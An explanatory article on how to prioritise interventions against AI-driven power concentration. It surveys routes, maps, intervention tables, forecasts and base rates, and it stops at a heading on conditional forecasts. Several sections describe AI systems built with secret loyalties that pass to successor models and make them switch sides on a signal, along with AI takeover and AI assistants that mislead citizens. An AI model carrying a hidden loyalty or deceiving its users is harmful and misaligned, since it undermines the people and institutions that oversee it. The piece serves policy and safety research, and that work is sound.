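# How to prioritise interventions against AI-driven power concentration when little is known about the problem

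## What AI-driven power concentration is and why choosing a response is hard

Extreme power concentration means that artificial intelligence (AI) has given a small group of people durable, largely unchecked control over the decisions that matter to everyone else. Some researchers who study the long-term effects of AI think this could happen within decades or sooner, because advanced systems may come to do most of the work that rulers and companies now need other people to do. These researchers disagree about how it would happen, and almost nobody has tried a countermeasure, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to choose among proposals with very little evidence.

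A common starting point is *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the profile, published it in April 2025 and updated it that December.

### What counts as extreme

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition. They set three conditions for extreme AI-driven power concentration. AI has to enable one actor or a few to acquire power, those actors have to use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that earned a fortune from AI but had no control over politics would fail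 the second condition, and a junta that used AI to take a capital but fell two years later would fail the third. Neither these conditions nor the definition above specifies how small the group must be; it could be one head of state or a committee of executives and officials.

Power is already very uneven. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But 80,000 Hours also points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and that the revenue of Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, equals around 0.6% of that output. Even this overstates Walmart's share, since revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys. Present inequality is bad, but it leaves many centres of power that can obstruct one another, which they could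 no longer do in the extreme case of AI-driven power concentration.

The other neighbouring problem is AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves end up in control, against the wishes of the people who built them. In extreme power concentration, the systems do what their controllers want, but those controllers represent very few people. The line between the two is blurry, and Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she draws it for analytical simplicity and doesn't think it marks a deep difference. A map of the problem on the forum LessWrong, also called *Extreme power concentration* and written by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, quotes Hadshar's colleague Tom Davidson describing both with nearly the same story, in which humanity builds superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. In a third scenario, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence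 bit by bit as they hand over more of the economy and government to AI, and AI systems rather than a few humans may end up with the power. The overlap mostly helps someone choosing an intervention. For example, a test that detects tampering with a model's goals is useful whether a person or another AI system did the tampering.

### Why AI labour changes the picture

Large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. A government needs soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will carry out its decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or go on strike. This need for cooperation limits how crazy a project can be, as Hadshar put it to 80,000 Hours, because a plan that most people find abhorrent can't get enough staff.

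She expects AI to remove that limit. If AI systems can do anything of economic value, most people lose the one asset nobody can confiscate from them, their labour, and can no longer threaten to withhold it. Money also becomes much easier to turn into work. A billionaire who wants more done today has to find people with the right skills and persuade them to take the job, and beyond a certain size the organisation stops working well. Running more copies of an AI system takes only more computing power. Computing power can also run short, but buying chips is much faster than raising a new generation of engineers.

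These changes would concentrate power only if some people gained more from them than others, and the worry is that they will. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and the rich can buy more computing power than anyone else. The gap would widen further with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems so quickly that one developer leaves the rest behind. The LessWrong map *Extreme power concentration* treats such a lead as only amplifying the problem, because automation by itself moves income from workers to owners of capital, and capital is in far fewer hands than labour is.

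All of this depends on how far automation goes. Hadshar said in the interview, recorded in December 2025, that if AI never advanced beyond its level at that time, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the range history has already seen. Further automation could also make power less concentrated for a while. If AI takes over desk work first, manual workers may become more valuable and have more leverage than before, and a democracy could use those years to strengthen its institutions. 80,000 Hours adds that strong competition might keep capable models in many hands, so power could stay distributed by default.

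### Three routes

A route is one of the ways in which power could become concentrated. The profile has three: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. (Other authors sort the problem by type of power or by stage.)

An AI-driven power grab is the deliberate use of AI to seize control of a government, company or other institution. Suppose the head of an AI company has its systems build a secret loyalty to that person into their successors, and each generation passes it on to the next. If the company is far ahead of its rivals, governments will buy its systems because no others are as good, and their inspectors will have no equally capable system to check them with. Some years later, the head of the company could signal the systems in the ministries and the army to change sides. The systems could also ignore certain orders without ever receiving a signal. Developers have so far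 produced only simple versions of such hidden objectives, which 80,000 Hours describes as easy to detect. But a coup may not need a large force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Economic forces could produce a similar outcome without a plot. Democratic governments look after their citizens partly because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies came to supply nearly all the revenue, governments would lose that reason, much as some oil-dependent states have. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours rough figures for oil's share of state revenue: about 30% in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, which the ruling family runs as its personal wealth. Norway is the hopeful case, either because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived or because it never depended on oil to the same degree.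 Existing democracies may also cope with AI revenue if the first explanation is right, but they may not if the second is, since AI could eventually supply almost all revenue. A few rough figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In a country like the United States, Hadshar pictures elections continuing, with candidates competing over who offers the best handouts while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

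Epistemic interference occurs when most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest, whether or not anyone intends this. The profile illustrates it with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems supply the analysis for a government council that oversees AI. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and its partner 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex systems, forecast that blocking it would lead to collapse and a Chinese lead. Citizens ask their own AI assistants, most of which come from one of the merging companies, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the nation. The proposal is quietly dropped. The bias in this story is deliberate, but careless training could produce a similar one.

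80,000 Hours calls this the least well-studied of the three, and the evidence is mixed. Hadshar's interviewer cited research co-authored by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, which found that most people still get their news from trusted mainstream sources and are harder to fool than one might think. Hadshar doubts that this will last once people get their news through AI assistants. The LessWrong map cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. The result is striking, but persuading individuals in a chat is still some way from making a whole society lose track of who governs it.

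The routes reinforce one another, and Hadshar worries most about combinations. Whoever seizes a leading company gets its income and some control over what people read. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. When people can't see what is going on, both of the other routes meet less resistance. In small coups, for example, a battalion can take a country if it controls the information environment, because the rest of the army hears that the coup has already succeeded and stays in barracks. A successful power grab does not necessarily complete the concentration of power, because no single institution makes all the important decisions today. Taking control of one government may be an intermediate step, or the last step after years of economic and epistemic change.

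### What people propose to do

Proposals fall roughly into three kinds. Governance interventions are rules or practices that bind those who develop or supply advanced AI, such as alignment audits, in which inspectors test a model for secret loyalties. Institutional interventions change the powers, procedures or capacities of public bodies so that they can check one another, for example by giving the legislature and the courts AI systems as good as the executive's. Epistemic interventions are tools or practices that help people and institutions find things out, judge, forecast or coordinate, such as a publicly available AI forecasting tool that a newspaper or a civil society group could use. Some interventions are cross-cutting, meaning they help against several routes to power concentration, and Hadshar leans towards these.

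There are many more proposals than people working on them. The profile counts "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations", fewer of them full-time, and says, "We don't know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything." The newer LessWrong map, *Extreme power concentration*, puts the number at "perhaps a dozen people working on it full-time". This second figure leaves out people who work on the problem part-time, and both figures are one author's estimate, so the difference doesn't mean that the field has shrunk.

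Funding has moved faster. As of September 2025, the profile reported only one known public grant round, worth $4 million, and some private money. The Future of Life Institute's *Mitigate AI-driven power concentration* lists projects from what appears to be that round, including an index of how AI enables power concentration under different types of government. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* offered grants of typically $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to eighteen months. Its announcement, *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, names twelve priority areas, which include governance interventions such as company policies against power concentration, institutional ones such as oversight of AI in government, and epistemic ones such as "AI tools to inform and empower citizens". Foundational research and field building are also on the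 list but fit none of these three kinds, since they aim to find out what to do and to ensure there are people to do it. The call closed on July 2, 2026, so most lessons from these grants will arrive in 2027 or later.

### Deep uncertainty

In the 80,000 Hours interview from March 2026, the interviewer asked Hadshar how to decide what to focus on. She began with what she called a non-answer, saying "it's appropriate to be really uncertain about this right now". She said researchers were still "fairly conceptually confused" and that she didn't want to settle on one threat too soon.

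This predicament is called deep uncertainty, which means that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An insurer doesn't know which house will burn down but has decent figures for how many will, whereas nobody has such figures for secretly loyal armies. People are unsure about three things here, and reducing each uncertainty would take different work.

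One difficulty is that people disagree about which routes to power concentration matter most. Hadshar and Davidson work at the same institute and both take power grabs seriously, but Hadshar puts more weight than Davidson does on economics and epistemics. She suspects that many power grabs would come at the end of a long, messy process. By then, she thinks, some new organisation of humans and AI systems might be the one seizing power, and clever plans to protect today's US government from a coup would be irrelevant. Other people find power grabs too far-fetched to plan for at all. A team that backs the wrong view could spend years on safeguards for military AI while the tax base shifts unnoticed. Better forecasts would help, up to a point.

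The interventions' effects are also uncertain, including whether they reduce or increase the risk. The alignment audit, for example, makes it harder for a company to stage a coup. But it would also remove a check that Hadshar imagines, in which a well-meaning company hides a loyalty in its systems so that it can switch them off if a government tries to seize power with them. Government oversight of AI companies has the opposite problem, since it restrains executives but gives officials more power to abuse. In both cases, some of the benefit may be a shift effect, which moves the chance of seizing power from one actor to another without reducing the total risk. 80,000 Hours warns that even publicity could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble in which each side tries to grab power before the others can. It concludes that most people should for now bear the risk in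 mind rather than work on it directly. Trials and case studies could reduce this uncertainty, but so far there are hardly any.

The last question is how bad the outcomes would be. At one end is a tyranny like that of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians, but with no elections or uprisings left to stop it. At the other end is a world in which most people are richer than anyone alive today but have no say in anything. A single dominant developer might even reduce some other dangers, since it would have no rival to race against and fewer people would have the means to make bioweapons. According to the profile, the net effect on other risks from AI is unclear. No one knows how long such a regime would last, either. A global hegemon would have no rivals like those that defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything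 lasts forever. Some of the disagreement about how bad these outcomes would be is about values. Hadshar says that some people would definitely rather have the US government than Google as dictator of the world, and others would definitely choose Google. More data won't settle that, or how much political freedom is worth to someone who is otherwise comfortable.

Researchers, funders and policy teams face the choice anyway. A researcher can do one or two projects in the next few years and mostly risks their own time. A funder such as Longview Philanthropy can back a dozen projects at once and let some fail. A policy team has fewer chances, because it depends on what a legislature or ministry is working on. A law that turns out to shift power to the wrong people is also hard to repeal.

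The task is much the same for all of them. They map the routes to power concentration and the possible interventions, forecast how likely each route is, and assess what each intervention would do, including any harm. They compare the interventions twice, once taking the probabilities at face value and once without trusting them. Then they decide whether to learn more before acting, divide their time or money, and choose signposts, which are observable quantities that would alter the plan if they changed.

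## Drawing up a working map of routes and interventions

A working map of this problem lists the ways power could become concentrated, in enough detail to see who would do what, and shows where each proposed intervention would act. It contains no probabilities and no estimates of how well the interventions work. Those come later, and they will miss any route or intervention left off the map.

Several researchers have already drawn maps that a planner can build on. But they divide the problem differently, and a planner who adopts one map will also miss what it leaves out.

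### What the existing maps bring out and leave out

Suppose a defence ministry replaces most of its soldiers with autonomous robots, all bought from one AI company. Planners using different maps would see different dangers in this.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, would lead the planner to look for people who could use AI to seize power. The report describes three risk factors: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and a few people could get exclusive access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as weapons design or hacking. In one of its scenarios, the military trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but, in the rush to deploy them, never settles which comes first. The planner would ask whom such robots would obey if the head of state gave an illegal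 order, and whether the company that made them had hidden a loyalty in them. The risk factors also make each other worse. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best AI research systems could use them to hide a loyalty that outsiders can't find.

Interventions follow readily from this map. Forethought recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing capabilities with several independent parties and buying military AI from more than one provider. The analysis doesn't depend on how many leading AI projects there are or whether the country is a democracy, but it assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. It is of little use when nobody is plotting to seize power, and a planner with only this map would see no problem as long as the robots obeyed the law perfectly.

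*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about replacing soldiers with robots, whoever commands them. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. A robot army depends less on the public than one made up of human soldiers. Competition pushes firms to replace people, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. A company that profits from replacing workers can then use the money to influence policy and public opinion, so the damage spreads beyond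 the economy.

This map is much harder to act on. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The process may also end with AI systems in charge, so a planner should mark which branches end with a few people in control. Otherwise the team may end up working on a different problem without deciding to.

The intelligence curse is a narrower account of structural change, about governments that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes. It identifies something measurable, the sources of public revenue, but it barely covers the ministry's robots. It also leaves out two economic mechanisms that 80,000 Hours describes, both speculative. One country or company could outgrow the rest of the world, and on a naive calculation it would end up with more than 99% of all resources if it kept its monopoly and its faster growth for long enough.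 Or the leader in AI could claim resources in space before anyone else.

A 2026 map also sorts the problem by kind of power, using sociologist Michael Mann's four sources, which are ideological, economic, military and political. People can often convert one kind into another, as when a rich donor backs a candidate, but the kinds are fairly independent. A general, for example, can command a division on a modest salary. On this map, the ministry's purchase moves military power from soldiers to whoever controls the robots, who may later turn it into political power. The three-route scheme puts military automation under power grabs, so a planner could overlook it when nobody is attempting one. But Mann's categories don't distinguish cases by intention or timing, so a general's plot and a slow change in purchasing habits both count as military.

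Stead and Hobbs treat the three conditions in their definition as stages. The last, entrenchment, is easy to leave out of a map that ends with the takeover. It includes dependence on a technology, which the ministry might develop after ten years with one supplier. Stead and Hobbs also give hardware its own category within the first stage, acquiring power. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

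None of these lists shows the order in which events might happen, but scenarios can. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, tells five stories about the coming years, each with two endings. In the story called Big AI, crises over deepfakes push the United States towards restricting open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms consolidate their control. In one ending, even governments can't challenge them. This story shows how a reasonable measure against deepfakes might help concentrate power, which is hard to see from a list of risk factors. But ten endings are a tiny sample of what could happen, and readers can easily mistake a vivid story for a likely one.

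### Deliberate actors or structural forces

The maps also reflect a disagreement about causes. Hadshar (2025), in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, reports that some people mostly worry about humans who deliberately seize power, and others about economic forces that empower a few people who may never have sought it. Among the first group, some fear the head of an AI company and others a head of state.

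Kulveit and colleagues take the structural view that small improvements in AI could disempower people without any coordinated power-seeking, because competitors will displace anyone who holds out against using it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios are technologically deterministic, because they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out how people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, which could slow or reverse the trend. He draws on Roland's *War and Technology*, which describes technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

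This is a fair complaint, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not manage it, because pressures in one area spill over into others. For example, the companies replacing workers also put pressure on the state that could protect those workers. The main question seems to be whether resistance gets organised while people still have wages, votes and the ability to strike. Jedlička offers historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, and Kulveit and colleagues offer an argument about incentives, but neither is enough to settle whether resistance would come in time.

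Resistance could also backfire. Jedlička himself expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, much as customers who fear a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. 80,000 Hours has a similar worry about a scramble for power. Even if Jedlička is right that people will fight back, someone could come out of the fight with far more power.

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating intention with speed. A president who weakens the courts over ten years is acting deliberately but slowly, while a careless release of very persuasive AI could confuse a whole population within months without anyone intending it. Hadshar points out that even someone who thinks power grabs matter most might want to intervene early, while the process still looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances.

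Audits and limits on access are a good use of money if stopping one would-be ruler removes most of the danger. If someone else would soon take that person's place, or if power would concentrate without any such person, it makes more sense to work on keeping ordinary people economically and politically necessary. Until there is better evidence, a planner should treat intention as one of the uncertain factors and include scenarios of both kinds.

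### Building scenarios step by step

Morphological analysis is a method for mapping routes and interventions with many uncertain factors at once. CFG used it to build its scenarios and published the steps.

Mapping starts with a list of factors. CFG collected 25 that could change major decisions about AI and kept the nine that were most independent of one another. It dropped public backlash as too far upstream, because a backlash matters mostly by making other factors, such as a treaty, more likely. It dropped job loss as too far downstream, because job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Dropping job loss would make little sense in a study of power concentration, where it matters a great deal whether anyone still needs people's labour. A planner can therefore borrow the procedure but should draw up a new list.

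Each factor then gets a few possible values. CFG used two values, yes and no, for all nine factors and set a threshold for each. Automated AI research, for example, counts as a yes once AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. This gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

The next step is to remove the combinations that make no sense. CFG looked for impossible pairs and triplets of values, which is much quicker than reading 512 descriptions because one impossible pair eliminates a quarter of them. It ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments wouldn't see AI as such an urgent national security matter without that automation. Finally, it grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical scenarios, and twenty outside experts criticised the drafts.

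A team can lose something important without noticing when it strikes out cases. CFG removed the case in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought the case unlikely. A planner concerned with power concentration would want it back, since it is one of the more hopeful cases for that problem. CFG also ruled out a clear front-runner together with a narrow US lead over China, unless there is a treaty. It defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of factors, but as at least a year in its explanation for the strike-out, and an American front-runner could easily have a lead that long. Even under the first definition, a Chinese front-runner seems possible.

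The published scenarios vary mainly in speed and centralisation. Either AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and yields narrower tools (CFG calls this "gradual"). In each case, either one actor dominates or several compete. A planner might add three yes-or-no factors: whether the people who control the leading systems try to seize power, whether the economy still needs most people's labour, and whether most people can find out what is going on. Together, these five factors make 32 combinations.

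Speed of progress needs three values (plateau, steady and fast) because "gradual" has two meanings. CFG uses it for progress that levels off, while Kulveit and colleagues use it for AI that keeps improving in small steps until it can replace people. If one value covered both, striking out gradual progress with an economy that no longer needs labour, because narrow tools can't replace everybody, would also delete the whole scenario of gradual disempowerment. With three values there are 48 combinations, and striking out a plateau with unneeded labour removes eight of them.

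Nobody can plan for the remaining forty, so the last step is to choose a few that differ as much as possible. These four would do as an illustration:

- Progress is fast, one developer dominates, its leaders try to seize power, the economy no longer needs most people, and the public is in the dark. This one is worth going through twice, once with a company head and once with a head of state.
- Progress is steady, several developers compete, nobody attempts a power grab, and the economy no longer needs most people, who can see perfectly well what is happening.
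- Progress is steady, several developers compete, nobody attempts a power grab, and people still have jobs, but their AI advisers mislead them about who makes the decisions.
- Progress levels off, several developers compete, and people keep both their jobs and their access to information, but a president uses the available AI to weaken the courts.

The last scenario tests whether an intervention would still be worth having if AI stalled. CFG deliberately assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and the planner shouldn't infer any for these four either.

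### The coverage table

Once the routes are listed, a planner can assess how each intervention affects each route. In the table below, "helps" means that the intervention could plausibly reduce the risk from that route, and "harms" means that it could plausibly increase it. "Unknown" means that there are arguments both ways or that nobody seems to have worked out the arguments.

| Intervention | Power grabs | Economic forces | Epistemic interference |
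|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI models for secret loyalties | helps | no effect | helps |
| Government oversight of AI companies | unknown | unknown | helps |
| Transparency about what AI can do, who uses it and which rules it follows | helps | unknown | helps |
| Sharing the best AI capabilities with legislatures, auditors and, where safe, the public | helps | unknown | helps |
| Buying military AI from several providers | helps | no effect | no effect |
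| Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income | no effect | unknown | no effect |
| AI tools that help people reason and coordinate | helps | unknown | helps |
| A halt to superintelligence development | unknown | helps | helps |

Most of these rows come from the lists of 80,000 Hours and Forethought, but the halt does not. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile objected that its list leaves out what they considered the best option, a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until people know how to make it safe. Someone replied that power could become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so the ban might have to cover roughly human-level AI, and soon. The commenter thought the ban would have to cover human-level AI anyway, because such systems could trigger an intelligence explosion.

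An early enough halt would keep people's labour valuable and give them more time to understand what is going on. Its effect on power grabs is harder to judge. All three of Forethought's risk factors require AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, so a halt should make coups harder. But a body strong enough to enforce the halt would be very powerful, and anyone who secretly broke it could get the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

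The income row is unknown for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay fairly rich through redistribution while losing their say in the economy. An income would help people live, but it's unclear how much leverage it would give them.

The halt is the only row with "helps" under economic forces. Without that row, a table copied from the 80,000 Hours list would have no "helps" in that column. Economic forces may be harder to influence, or fewer people may have looked for ways to influence them, but the table doesn't show which.

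### How the table can mislead

The number of cells marked "helps" in an intervention's row is a poor guide to what to fund, because it depends on how the planner divides the routes into columns. With three routes, audits and transparency each help against two. If the planner splits power grabs into Forethought's three risk factors, the table has five columns, and transparency helps in four of them while audits help in two. Audits help with secret loyalties but do little about a system that openly obeys one leader, or about exclusive access. Transparency plausibly helps with all three, since published rules would reveal whom a system obeys and records of computing use could expose secret training or exclusive access. If the planner instead keeps power grabs as one column and merges economic forces and epistemic interference into another called "structural forces", audits help in every column,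 even though they do nothing for wages.

Merging columns can also hide harm. No cell in the table is marked "harms", mainly because the column for power grabs combines company heads with heads of state. If the planner separates them, the entry for government oversight changes from "unknown" to "helps" for power grabs by company heads and "harms" for those by heads of state, which shows that oversight may shift the risk from one group to the other. A column is usually worth splitting when an intervention would have opposite effects on its two halves.

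Early attachment to one scenario is harder to notice, because the team's table still fills up. A team that begins with a secretly loyal army will list audits and procurement rules, but it will miss the president who weakens the courts with ordinary AI tools, because that scenario doesn't need a secret loyalty. CFG made a mild version of this mistake. It first assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. After outside feedback, it added an ending in which the rivals stay hostile for years without fighting. One precaution is to have people with different views draw their own maps before they see anyone else's.

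A filled cell isn't evidence, either. Each "helps" above rests on an argument, sometimes a quick one. Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, describes her case as a half-hour note. She argues that control of information has played a significant role in past coups and in democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of elections, courts and other checks. That is good reason to think information will matter again, but it doesn't show that AI tools would help the defenders more than the plotters. The planner should write the reason next to each cell and mark whether it comes from an argument, a historical case or a trial. At present almost every cell would be marked "argument". 80,000 Hours also says of its own list that it isn't clear how much of the problem would remain if people carried out all of it.

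### Which disagreements matter

A map is useful if it shows which disagreements would change the choice of intervention. Many disagreements wouldn't affect that choice. A funder considering audits, for example, can ignore the argument about whether human power grabs and AI takeover are separate problems.

Whether to fear a company head or a head of state matters much more, since government oversight could be a good investment against the first but dangerous under the second. It also matters whether deliberate actors or structural forces are expected to concentrate power. Someone who expects a plot has a strong reason to fund military procurement rules, but those rules would do nothing about an unplanned shift in the tax base.

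Hadshar suspects that epistemic interference might have an early point of no return, because people who can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too. If she is right, a funder should pay for reasoning tools early, even if a power grab is the more likely route.

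## Forecasting how likely each route is

How much attention a planner should give each route or scenario depends partly on how likely it is. Very few people have published probability estimates. Most of these estimates are about power grabs and democratic backsliding, and there seem to be none for power becoming concentrated through economic forces or epistemic interference.

### The published forecasts

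The forecast with the most participants is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of the current ten, China and Russia, are authoritarian.

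The other probabilities come from far fewer people. Tom Davidson gave a personal guess about the United States in *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, a July 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, has the transcript, titled *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In October 2025, Alex Kastner published his team's guesses about company heads in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*.

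Brandt and Segal present a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. The survey ran from April 30 to June 16, 2026, and drew 362 responses, mostly from North America. The council recruited participants through its membership and a network of foreign policy institutes.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline and condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
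| LEAP experts (median) | Two of today's eight largest democracies turn authoritarian, for a total of four or more | 2040, if AI progress is rapid | about 25% |
| LEAP experts (median) | The total reaches five or more | 2040, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters (medians) | Number of authoritarian countries among the ten | 2040, no condition | about two |
| Davidson | An AI-enabled coup, with the United States in mind | within 30 years | "10% or something" |
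| Davidson | The same risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI | within 30 years | around 2% |
| AI Futures Project team | The head of an AI company uses AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world | no deadline, if AI itself does not take over | 2% to 20% |
| Council on Foreign Relations respondents | Only two or three actors can build the most advanced AI | 2035, no condition | 46% of respondents expect it |

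Rapid progress here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's count uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index, which classifies countries that score below four out of ten as authoritarian, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026).

### Why the numbers can't be averaged

The 46% in the last row is the share of respondents who left a slider, which ran from 0 to 100, on the side that meant concentration. It isn't a probability. The scores clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with only 10% between 40 and 60, although respondents were far from certain of their predictions. The result also depends heavily on respondents' ages: 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, but only 32% of those aged 65 or older, the largest age group, did. A younger sample might well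 have produced a majority expecting concentration. The question was also about who can build advanced AI, which differs from who holds power, so the council would count it as diffusion if dozens of dictatorships each had their own AI.

The others are probabilities, but of different events. A coup in the United States that left every other democracy intact would count in Davidson's forecast but would raise the LEAP total only to three. In Kastner's scenario, the company head rules from behind an elected president and Congress still meets. It's hard to say how the EIU would score that.

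The AI Futures figure also leaves out every future in which AI systems take over. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover at an illustrative 30% would have to multiply the team's range by 0.7, which gives 1.4% to 14%. The estimate has no deadline either, so nobody will ever be able to show that it was too high. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that old long-range forecasts were likewise often too imprecise to score.

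The average of 25%, 10% and 11% (the middle of the AI Futures range) is about 15%, but that isn't the probability of any event anyone has described.

Most of these events also fall short of extreme power concentration. A country can become authoritarian without AI playing any part, and its government may fall a few years later. In other cases the threshold can be too strict. The United States lost 0.2 points on the EIU's scale in 2025, which the EIU singled out as a glaring exception to the general stability. A country that started at eight points and lost 0.2 every year would still have about five in 2040. It would not count as authoritarian, even though its courts and elections might be in a terrible state by then.

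### Base rates

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a group of similar cases, known as a reference class. The hard part of using a base rate is choosing the class. The planner then calculates the rate and assumes it will hold in future.

For coups, the usual source is a dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, which lists attempts around the world since 1950. They count open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. This definition suits military coups but leaves out two of the power grabs that worry researchers most: one by a president who dismantles the courts, since the president is already the sitting leader, and one by the head of an AI company, who isn't a state insider. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that military coups are very rare in mature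 democracies. He considers executive coups, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power, rare but much more plausible, and gives Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary as examples.

There is far more data on backsliding. The V-Dem Institute, which publishes *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), has data on 202 countries and territories going back to 1789. The EIU's index is smaller, but LEAP uses it. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, reports that seven countries in the index changed category in 2025, only two of them for the worse. Moldova became a hybrid regime, the category between democracy and authoritarian rule, and Angola became authoritarian. None of the 77 countries that began the year as democracies turned authoritarian.

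LEAP's 25% is compatible with this. Suppose the eight large democracies all face the same risk, and what happens in one has no effect on the others. For there to be a 25% chance that at least two turn authoritarian by 2040, each needs a chance of about 12%, or slightly under 1% a year. If all 77 democracies had faced that risk in 2025, there would still have been about an even chance that none turned authoritarian, so one year without a case is only weak evidence against the forecast. The eight also aren't really independent. If AI strengthened surveillance everywhere at once, two could turn authoritarian together, so the 25% could be right even if the risk for each was below 12%.

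A longer record helps only if the planner knows which cases to include. According to The Caravel's *Report Paints a Sobering Picture for the Future of Democracy*, about V-Dem's 2025 report, only nine of 27 democracies that had started to become less democratic were still democracies at the end of 2024. Democracy Without Borders notes that V-Dem's 2026 report names the United States, the United Kingdom and Italy among the countries that have newly started to become less democratic. All three are among LEAP's eight. They seem to have a two-in-three chance of failing if the planner groups them with other backsliding democracies, but they seem quite safe if grouped with other rich, long-established ones. The two-thirds figure is probably too high, because V-Dem puts countries that have started to recover on a separate list. Even so, the choice of comparison group affects the estimate more than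 careful counting could.

The choice of index matters too. The United States fell from 28th to 34th place on the EIU's index in 2025. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, it fell from 20th to 51st and its score dropped by 24%, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. The V-Dem index gives heavy weight to whether courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, which may explain much of the difference.

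### Why AI may break the reference class

Every coup in the historical record depended on people, whom sufficiently capable AI could replace. In one Ghanaian case that Davidson describes, a junta eventually handed power back because discontent was widespread and it couldn't run the country without everyone else's cooperation. In the United States, the base rate of military coups is low largely because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be as well. That rate is of very little use for predicting what robots would do, because their loyalties depend on whoever programs them. Davidson reckons that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of only a tenth of the robots if the rest were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

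AI could also lower the risk below the old rates. If the AI systems running an army and a civil service all refused to help with a coup, Davidson would expect democracy to be much more secure than it is now. He thinks this is achievable but not the default outcome.

His estimate for the United States shows how someone might adjust a base rate. He starts with around 2% over 30 years, based on existing political trends, and raises it fivefold to around 10%. He does so because he expects AI to improve quickly and sees a lack of interest in regulating AI companies and weak limits on the president. These are fairly good reasons, but no dataset could show whether the right multiplier is two, five or twenty.

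Base rates are most useful for a scenario in which AI progress levels off and a president uses the available tools to weaken the courts. They become less useful as AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials.

### Conditional forecasts

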